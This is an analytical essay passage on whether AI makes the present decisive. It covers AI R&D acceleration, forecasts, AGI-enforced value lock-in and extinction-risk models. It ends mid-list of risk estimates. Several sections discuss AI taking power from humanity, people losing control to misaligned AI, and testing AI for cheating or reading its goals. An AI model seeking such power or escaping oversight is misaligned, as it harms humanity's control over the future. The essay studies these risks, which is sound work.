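Some evidence on research judgement supports him. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples but can reach only the lowest branches. An AI company with such agents would see quick gains at first, and might wrongly expect them to continue.

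METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. It then gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each for computing. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The contest tests incremental improvement, which should suit AI better than inventing a new approach, although people had already made the easiest improvements.

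A more recent development somewhat weakens Ord's case. Since about 2024, models have been able to improve their answers by reasoning for longer, but early ones benefited only up to the length of reasoning they were trained on. In a post of 9 November 2026 for Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, James Tillman argues that some models now keep improving well beyond that point. A company could then use an enormous amount of computing on a single important question, such as how to find a better learning algorithm, without first training the model on many questions of that size. Tillman thinks companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics where a model can check whether it is making progress. The method would still require computing, and may not help companies choose which question to work on.

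### Where things stood in 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected a fault that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at about four months.

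By May 2026 METR could no longer measure the best models properly. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not give reliable results above that length. A model with a two-day time horizon would still fail at half of two-day tasks, and METR's tasks have clear goals, unlike much real research. As Ord points out, even if the trend continued perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI.

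AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Programmers outside AI companies have found that the amount of code written is a poor guide to finished work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported a more direct figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

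Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This may be because people still do the slowest parts of the work. An explosion could still come, since AI's contribution might be small one year and dominant two years later.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. They estimate that progress can keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%, which would double it every five points. They put the actual gain since coding agents came into use at about 9% per point, which doubles productivity every eight points.

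The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and those reports may overstate the speedup. But Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the figure is rising, and they think self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration very loose. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

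It may be hard to notice when the loop becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. When the number is above one, each improvement in AI leads to more than one equivalent improvement in the next generation. AI could cross that threshold before anyone saw progress speed up, just as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

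### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different events in mind.

- Clark of Anthropic gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in May 2026.
- More than 20 researchers wrote in a paper of 28 September 2026 that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported their findings.
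- Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, according to its question list in July 2026.
- Ord gives 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred.
- The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and require AI to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

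Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could automate a months-long research project in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer in 2040. Clark has a stake in a company that builds AI, while the institute says that its experts have tended to underestimate progress on tests of AI. The forecasts vary so widely that an imminent explosion is neither established nor refuted.

### Why speed is not enough

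In the introduction to a plain-language account of his growth model for Open Philanthropy, Roodman writes that the range of possible futures is wide and calls the present a "moment of potential leverage". His equation doesn't model this leverage. It allows for very different levels of output in 2050, but it includes no way for anyone to choose between them and no term for political systems or values that might outlast the growth.

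MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The first Moon landing would have come in 1929 and the Cuban missile crisis in late 1928. If every other process had sped up equally, the same events would have happened in the same order, and the only difference a thousand years later would be their dates. Even if AI brings a century of discoveries forward by 90 years, those 90 years are less than 0.01% of a future lasting a million years.

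If a century of events were compressed into a decade, people would not think or negotiate ten times faster to match. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. Such compression would therefore pass the test of concentration in time, and people would probably make more mistakes. They could reverse some of these, such as a hasty patent law, however fast the economy was growing, but they might never recover from a nuclear war. A period of slow growth could settle far more of the future than a period of explosive growth, if a world government used existing technology to make itself impossible to remove.

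## How could AI settle features of the future permanently?

No government has yet made itself impossible to remove, though many have tried to keep one set of beliefs in force. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558 after five years on the throne, and her half-sister Elizabeth soon outlawed the Mass. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia and purged their own party, but they held the capital for less than four years before a Vietnamese army drove them out. Pope Innocent III had more success against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France. His crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the Church could not prevent the Reformation less than two centuries later.

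Rulers lose control of the future for several reasons. They die and their heirs want different things, or the officials and soldiers they depend on have their own interests. Later generations reinterpret an institution's founding documents, since nobody can ask the founders what they meant. Foreign armies invade, plagues and droughts weaken the state, and inventions such as the printing press give power to new groups. Farming, steam and electricity left all of these causes in place, and industrialisation made new inventions more frequent. If AI could remove most of these causes, it would be a different kind of transition from the earlier ones.

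### Preserving a goal and acting on it

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal might be to keep government democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, honour a particular religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

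They first consider how an institution could preserve its founders' wishes. Even a long constitution leaves most future cases open, but an AGI could preserve a mind that understood those wishes and could judge cases the founders never imagined. Since that mind would be a digital file, error correction could keep it intact. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and the institution keeps three copies, compares them annually and goes with the majority. An error then survives only if the same bit flips in two copies in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. A file of ten trillion bits, roughly the size of a large AI model, would still pick up about 30 errors a year. With seven copies, the same bit would have to flip in at least four of them in the same year, and the whole file would have about a one-in-3,000 chance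 of acquiring any error in a million years. If the copies are in different places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

The institution must also act on its goal. Today it would have to employ people, who also care about their safety, status and families. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems could eventually be more dependable. Developers could build them without competing desires, test them in simulated crises that offer chances to cheat, and perhaps read their reasoning directly. Regimes often fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but robots that shared the regime's goal would follow the order.

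An AGI that runs an institution has to keep learning, and learning could change its values. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that shift with experience, and an AI's values may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose that, before an important decision, the institution start up a fresh copy of the original AGI, tell it what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

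The fresh copy would need a briefing on everything that had happened since it was made, and whoever briefed it could sway its judgement by leaving things out. To reduce this danger, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and let them confer. A majority vote among them would remove random errors, but it would not correct a flaw in the original, because every copy would share it. A very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any question that might unsettle them, even if that meant halting philosophy or technology. But if it halted technology too soon, it might never be able to leave the Earth, and would be destroyed when the Earth was.

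The remaining threat is interference from outside. The natural disasters most likely to threaten civilisation would do their harm mainly by blocking the sun with dust for a few years, and a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy. A dominant institution could manufacture enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber its human opponents. It could also watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues make exceptions for alien civilisations, which might already be stronger, and for the eventual end of usable energy.

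### What the argument requires

Several things would have to be true for such an institution to last:

- Developers build AGI that can do every job the institution needs done.
- They solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend, well enough to check those goals after the AI has learned new things.
- The institution dominates the world, or has treaties with its rivals that none of them can break.
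- Careful reflection does not lead every intelligent mind to the same values.
- People with enough power want to bind the future in this way.

Nobody has yet met the second condition. Finnveden and colleagues don't expect history to continue as before if alignment remains unsolved, because people who kept building more capable AI might lose control to it.

Finnveden and colleagues make their strongest claim about a world in which most economic and military power supports the institution. Forethought's essay also considers less complete control. A single country could bind itself internally, which would matter in the long run if it later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AGI enforce it. Each would have to verify that the other had no hidden systems and that every military and police AI on both sides obeyed the treaty,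 which would mean reading an AI's goals from the billions of numbers inside it.

If nearly every mind that thinks carefully arrives at the same values, then institutions that keep reflecting on their values will end up with similar ones, whoever founded them. Only institutions that stopped reflecting could keep different values.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting institutions are feasible. They accept that almost nobody may want to create one whose goals they couldn't later change. But they suspect that the world's values might become stable without much deliberate effort once people stop dying of old age and no major inventions are left to make.

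### Other ways to stay in control

Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him within three years. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of him, which would not age, could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing could have a similar effect, since the people in power when it arrived might still hold power thousands of years later.

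Rulers who could choose their successors' values could preserve their own values after they die. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers decide what they want, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could design his subjects would not need to spy on them, because they would sincerely approve of him.

Values could also stop changing in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who designed their children to share their own morals could stop that progress. But if each generation altered the next slightly, always in the same direction, people might become unrecognisable within a few centuries.

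Adults might also make their own beliefs and loyalties permanent. A believer could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irreversible. Ordinary people might feel pressure to do the same with the opinions their neighbours expected of them. Someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, has no motive to undo either choice.

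Other developments would make disruption less likely. Once scientists have discovered nearly everything, no new weapon or means of communication will upset the existing order. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. Several powers could also coexist indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches each gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks defenders could keep their advantage permanently if they still had it when technology stopped advancing.

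Space settlement might produce this situation, because star systems may be very hard to conquer. Whoever claimed one first could keep it, and the rule for allocating them would determine who held power for as long as the stars lasted. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that sending small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. But people now use about one part in 20 trillion of that output, so someone would first have to build an enormous system to collect enough energy.

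### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler would not need all of these technologies at once. MacAskill describes a world government that can at first be confident of staying in power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then uses the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

A government that faces a steady 1% risk of overthrow each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a decade, but only one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If it instead has a 90% chance of surviving each of MacAskill's stages, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, by which time it will have ruled for more than 10,000 years. If the risk also halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of never falling.

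This depends on whether time in power makes a government more secure that quickly. Past rulers also used their time to strengthen their hold, but old age limited what they could gain. AI might remove that limit, and the new technologies described above might arrive within years of one another. If they do, the point of no return could come before anyone has the means to keep power permanently, because a government would only have to last until the next tool for keeping power became available.

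MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the long-run future. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive, in a modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States won a race to build superintelligence and established AGI institutions based on those values, the values might last indefinitely, and the founders would owe most of their influence to AI.

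### The one-third estimate

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. Those other causes would therefore settle more than a sixth of the total uncertainty about how valuable the future will be. The estimate is a personal judgement. His Forethought essay gives no calculation for it, and he says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen.

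His argument starts with the chance of AGI arriving, which Metaculus forecasters put at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 when he wrote in August 2025. He then argued that advanced AI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a shorter version for newsletter readers, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three.

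MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest. Its leaders would want surveillance and other controls to get through a dangerous period when small groups might be able to make biological weapons. Once they could live indefinitely, they would also have selfish reasons to keep those controls in place. People have tried to entrench their power throughout history, so he thinks some of those who could do it permanently would try.

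These reasons are consistent with estimates other than MacAskill's one-third. Someone who saw a 50% chance of a transition that would settle two-thirds of the uncertainty would reach his figure. A more sceptical person might accept a 90% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 60% chance that explosive growth would follow, but only a 30% chance that growth would lead to lasting control. If such control would settle half the uncertainty, the expected fall in uncertainty would be about 8%. The disagreement would come almost entirely from the chance of lasting control and the share of uncertainty it would settle, which are the numbers with the least evidence behind them.

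### Do effects wash out?

Many people think the effects of anything we do will eventually fade or become impossible to predict. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) models a donor who receives signals about how much good two projects will do, one soon and the other in the distant future. Signals about the further future are noisier, so she should trust the signal about the distant project less.

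A standard formula in statistics shows how much less. If the donor starts out expecting a project to achieve nothing, the share of the signal she should believe is:

variance of her initial uncertainty / (variance of her initial uncertainty + variance of the noise)

She should believe half of what the signal indicates if the noise has the same variance as her initial uncertainty, and a hundredth if the noise has 99 times that variance. A distant project with a signal that noisy would have to look 50 times as good as a nearby one with equal variances before she preferred it.

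According to Riley Harris's summary of *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad makes a related argument that long-term effects are relevant to decisions only in special cases. Our actions may not have lasting effects, we may be unable to predict the effects that do last, and we may not recognise the options that would help. MacAskill could accept this and reply that founding the first AGI institutions would be one of the special cases.

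The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the argument further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that even if we could justifiably guess that an action was more likely to do good than harm a billion years from now, its chance of doing good would still be negligible, because small probabilities of failure compound over time. For example, an effect with a 99.9% chance of surviving each thousand years has about a 37% chance of surviving a million years and less than a one in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of surviving a billion.

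This calculation assumes that the risk in each period stays the same. Lock-in would lower the risk, but critics can point out that nothing in history has become that stable. MacAskill's comparison with a roulette wheel only partly answers them. It shows that a long period of change can end, but the ball settles because friction slows it and nobody pushes it again. The technologies MacAskill describes would have to act as the friction, and anyone who doubts that they would has no reason to be persuaded by the comparison.

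He has a better reply to people who make an exception for AI takeover. If AI took power from humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks this would be a loss a million years from now must already believe that an event this century can affect how good a distant civilisation will be, not just whether one exists.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calculates how stable an effect would have to be. In his model, someone tries to improve the world, and the difference they make lasts until a later event cancels it. For instance, a revolution might overthrow a good constitution, or the country might have adopted a similar one anyway. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt).

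For a civilisation that stays on Earth and doesn't grow, the expected benefit is approximately:

p × v / r

Here p is how much the action raises the chance of the better state, and v is the value of a year in that state. Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He estimates that work to reduce extinction risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. If survival is worth six billion years of healthy life annually, the long-term project does more good only when r is below about 12 in a billion per year, or one cancelling event every 83 million years.

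The requirement is less strict if people settle other stars, because the value at stake then grows roughly with the cube of time. In that case, r must be below 0.000135, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years. Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic figures. With more generous values for p and v, even the Earth-bound project comes out ahead if r is below 0.006, or about one event every 170 years. He uses extinction as his example because it is easiest to quantify, but he intends the model to apply to political institutions and moral values as well.

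Nobody knows the value of r, and this uncertainty favours the long-term project. In the version with space settlement, lowering r from one in a thousand to one in 100 million multiplies the expected benefit by about a quadrillion. Even a small chance that r is very low can therefore outweigh everything else. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people are unwilling to base decisions on.

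In this model's terms, Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make r extremely small. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs r to be below about seven in ten million. People could not confirm this by observation, because even 10,000 years without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that r was below about three in 10,000. Anyone who believes in a million-year lock-in must therefore rely on understanding how the institution works, and they may have overlooked a way it could fail.

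### Takeover or selection?

Hanson, the economist who divided history into growth modes, raised a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*. He said MacAskill had confused two processes that could stop values from changing. One is a takeover, in which a single immortal power imposes fixed values on everyone else. The other is selection, in which many groups compete until the values that best help their holders survive and spread become the most common.

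The distinction affects whether AI would be a hinge. After a takeover, the future depends on who won, so AI would have settled something that was open before. But selection might favour the same values whatever the starting point. The resulting stable future would then have been likely all along, and AI would mainly have changed when it came about.

Hanson doesn't think immortality is enough to produce either a takeover or stable values. Many immortal beings could keep competing, much as bacteria do. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly as the systems around it change. He thinks only Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, comes close to explaining a permanent takeover, and he considers that scenario unlikely. Even a successful ruler of the Earth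 would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

The 2025 essay answers some of this. Firms and nations change partly because new people keep joining them and cannot consult the founders. An institution run by AGI could replace its staff with copies and check every important decision against the original. MacAskill also relies less on a single AI than he did in the book, since he now allows for alliances, treaties and a lasting balance of power. Hanson's point about software remains a problem. A perfect copy of an old program may be useless in a changed world, but if an institution keeps updating its AI systems, their values may drift.

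A reader of the Forethought summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight or compete indefinitely, and then natural selection would continue and the future would be no more fixed than the course of evolution. MacAskill's remarks on defence suggest a reply, since selection weakens if nobody can conquer anyone else. AI systems might also compete equally well whatever their ultimate goals, because more resources help achieve nearly any goal, and that would weaken selection too.

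Competition could still favour some values over others. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that, without cooperation, competitors have to devote resources to military and economic strength to avoid falling behind, which leaves less for whatever they value. Groups that cared about little except growth would give up the least, and could claim the most territory before it ran out. The space settlement MacAskill describes may therefore include a period of fierce selection before the boundaries become permanent.

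MacAskill's book favoured a long period of reflection before humanity did anything irreversible, with limits on competition between societies in the meantime. Hanson thinks any central authority strong enough to enforce those limits would be the most likely cause of a lock-in.

### Who would take control, and would they keep it?

MacAskill's argument that AI could enable a takeover depends on accelerating growth. If AI capability doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. A small lead could therefore become decisive, but only if the acceleration happens, and the evidence for that is inconclusive. The leader would also need time to turn better AI into factories and weapons, during which its rivals could steal the AI, or threaten nuclear war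 if they expected to lose everything by waiting.

People who win power usually want to keep it, as MacAskill's examples from Innocent III to Pol Pot show, but they may not want to fix their values permanently. A ruler who lets incorruptible machines enforce a constitution gives up his freedom to amend it. He might prefer to keep that freedom, and over several centuries he might change his mind about many things or even hand power back.

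MacAskill expects a dictatorship to make lock-in more likely, though he accepts that it would leave several futures possible. He reasons that a dictator rarely has to answer moral arguments and may never hear them. The people who seek that much power are also more likely than most to be cruel. Even someone with good intentions might think it reckless to leave the future open. Democrats and fascists would both have a strong reason to rule out the other's system permanently if they could.

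Some of MacAskill's critics accept that AI could have permanent effects but doubt that we can say whether those effects would be good or bad. Immortal rulers might keep their prejudices forever, or they might learn from mistakes that every generation of mortals repeats. If the good and bad possibilities balance out on every path, then every path has the same expected value, and the variance formula gives a settled share of zero. MacAskill's case is therefore strongest for outcomes that clearly differ in value. Anyone who expects a million years under a sadistic dictator to be worse than a million years of widely shared power already accepts that at least one kind of lock-in would change how much the future is worth.

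## Does the danger of catastrophe make this the decisive period?

A catastrophe could settle the future without anyone keeping control of it, as a dictator would, because extinction would leave nobody to make later choices. On the Time of Perils view, that possibility makes the present decisive, but this requires the risk of extinction to be high now and lower in later centuries. If the risk stayed just as high, ours would be one dangerous century among many, and its survivors would probably not last long anyway.

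### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, turned this observation against some of the people who worry most about extinction. He uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing that happens after extinction has any value. The future is then worth:

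v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by one tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by two percentage points. Survival secures this century's value, v, plus a future worth 4v, so the cut adds 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. In general, cutting a risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, and survival is worth v/r, so the r's cancel and the cut adds fv. Halving a 20% risk therefore does as much good as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk altogether adds only v.

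Now suppose the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in each century afterwards. Survivors get v + 999v, so the same cut adds 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, which is 200 times as much. This century is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the lower risk in later centuries.

The danger also has to end soon. If it lasts for N centuries, and the future after that is worth V, Thorstad's formula for the value of the cut is:

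fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The table applies it to a one-tenth cut in this century's risk, with the risk at 20% for as long as the danger lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

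The values drop towards the right because people also have to survive the other dangerous centuries, and at a 20% risk per century they have only about an 11% chance of surviving ten. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on getting through it. The other is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time.

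In the model, a dangerous century stands out as pivotal only if later centuries are much safer. If the risk stays at 20% per century, this century settles 20% of the variance in the future's value, and every later century that people live to see settles 20% of what remains. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, this century settles about 17% of the variance, and no later one settles more than 0.1% of what remains.

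Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions, but reducing risk still adds little value when risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, because people multiply and spread, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 4.5v when the risk is 20% in every century and 49,950v when it is 0.2%, where v is the value of this century. If every century is instead worth v, cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them at once adds only five-ninths of v when the risk starts at 20%.

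Preventing a catastrophe is still important, since v is the value of a century of life for billions of people. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. But that would be an excellent reason to act in any century, so it doesn't help show that this one is special.

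Uncertainty about later risk also greatly affects the value of the cut. Someone might give only a one-in-ten chance that risk will fall to 0.1% after this century and otherwise expect it to stay at 20%. For them, the cut is worth 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, almost all of it from the unlikely case. Thorstad therefore needs to show that such a fall is very improbable. In 2022 he called the claim that risk will fall this way probably false. In the later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, he says only that the three arguments for it that he examines are inconclusive, which is compatible with a one-in-ten chance.

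### Would the danger fall?

People who think the present is very dangerous have trouble explaining why the danger would later fall 200-fold, as it does in the worked example. They usually blame powerful new technology for the danger, but later technology will be more powerful, so by their reasoning the danger should grow.

Parfit and Sagan hoped that settling other planets would make humanity safer. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimated the existential risk from all natural causes this century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes, and he attributed most of the total to engineered pathogens and AI. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the Earth would be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists", and a pathogen could travel on a spaceship. Colonies around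 distant stars would have years of warning, but he expects building them to take many millennia.

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) starts from much the same worry. He suspects that humanity won't last without "a real game-changer", and that dealing with individual risks won't be enough. Distant space colonies might be such a game-changer if people could build them soon. MacAskill thinks people could, but only after an intelligence explosion, so they would first have to survive the arrival of advanced AI.

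Ord compares humanity to a young person who has grown strong before growing wise, but who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad asks how much difference these virtues would make. A government acting for everyone would have about six times as many people to protect as India's or China's does now, and twenty times as many as that of a country with 5% of the world's people. He concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far short of what the pessimist needs. This calculation is strange because it measures how much a government would care about the risk, not how much the risk would fall. If safety measures are cheap, a government that cared twenty times as much might remove nearly all the risk. Thorstad is more convincing about patience, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

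In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which risk is low and stays low. He expects norms, treaties and institutions to bring it closer over several decades. He was encouraged that the United Nations had taken up the subject and that 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He was less encouraged by the response to Covid, in which people united against the virus for a few months and then divided along the usual political lines. He also found British and American spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing.

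**Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed what Thorstad in 2022 called probably the best argument for a fall. As people get richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising while a country industrialises and then falling. In Aschenbrenner's model:

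risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and the Greek letters are constants. If ε and β are both 1, the risk depends only on the ratio of C to H, so the ratio of H to C would have to rise 200-fold to cut the risk from 20% to 0.1%. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, a society that allocates its resources ideally will eventually drive the risk towards zero. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, this result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast.

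Thorstad objects that the largest risks come from research rather than consumption, and that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Real governments also don't allocate resources ideally, because each would prefer the others to pay.

**Aligned AI.** Thorstad sets this argument aside in both versions of the paper because it raises too many other questions. That is a large omission for the hinge of history hypothesis, since many people who believe in a time of perils expect AI to end it. An AI that was far more capable than people and had the goals its makers intended might detect a new pathogen within hours, design a vaccine, verify arms treaties and find anyone building a dangerous AI. In Bostrom's version, a single authority manages every existential risk. This would answer the objection that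 later technology will be more dangerous, because the protection would improve along with the threats. The protection could also arrive quickly, which would put humanity in the first column of the table.

But somebody would have to solve alignment before anyone else built a powerful AI without solving it. An authority able to prevent every catastrophe would also have most of the powers it needed to stay in office forever. If many aligned systems shared the work instead, they would protect people only where defending is easier than attacking, and nobody knows whether defending against biological weapons will be easier than attacking with them. Still, this is the only one of the four arguments that gives a plausible way for the risk of catastrophe to fall very far within a century, and it relies on the technology that Ord considers the greatest danger.

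### Nuclear weapons

People who believe in a time of perils usually date it from 1945, as Ord does in *The Precipice*. However, MacAskill notes that Parfit said in the Oxford talk that there were many ways history might end soon, but that nuclear war was probably not one of them. Whether nuclear war would end history mattered to Parfit because he thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people and left survivors whose descendants could rebuild.

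Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over a century. His estimate was this low partly because scientists knew of no way for an all-out war, with the arsenals of the time, to kill everyone. If that estimate is right and there were no other existential dangers, we would already be living in one of the safe centuries of Thorstad's example.

By 2024 Ord thought the nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and disarmament, had withdrawn. He expected arsenals to grow, perhaps a great deal, and larger arsenals might make extinction possible after all.

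The world has gone more than eighty years without a second nuclear war, but this is weak evidence that the danger is small. Even if the risk were 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2026.

Governments have had some success in controlling nuclear weapons, but the danger remains after eight decades, and nothing about the weapons themselves will end it. AI could both begin a dangerous period and end one, which gives it a better claim than nuclear weapons to mark the decisive period.

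### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

In 2020 Ord gave these rough estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics, mainly engineered | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Ord considered AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. In the 2024 talk, he said that none of his risk estimates had changed much. Climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while the evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. Language models had learned a lot about human values from human writing, and they were not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book didn't directly apply to them. But some of the largest companies had begun to race one another. Ord also expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, and companies have since gone a long way towards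 doing so, which removes some of the reassurance. In the July 2026 interview, he still ranked misaligned AI as the century's greatest existential risk.

Other estimates vary enormously:

- Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.
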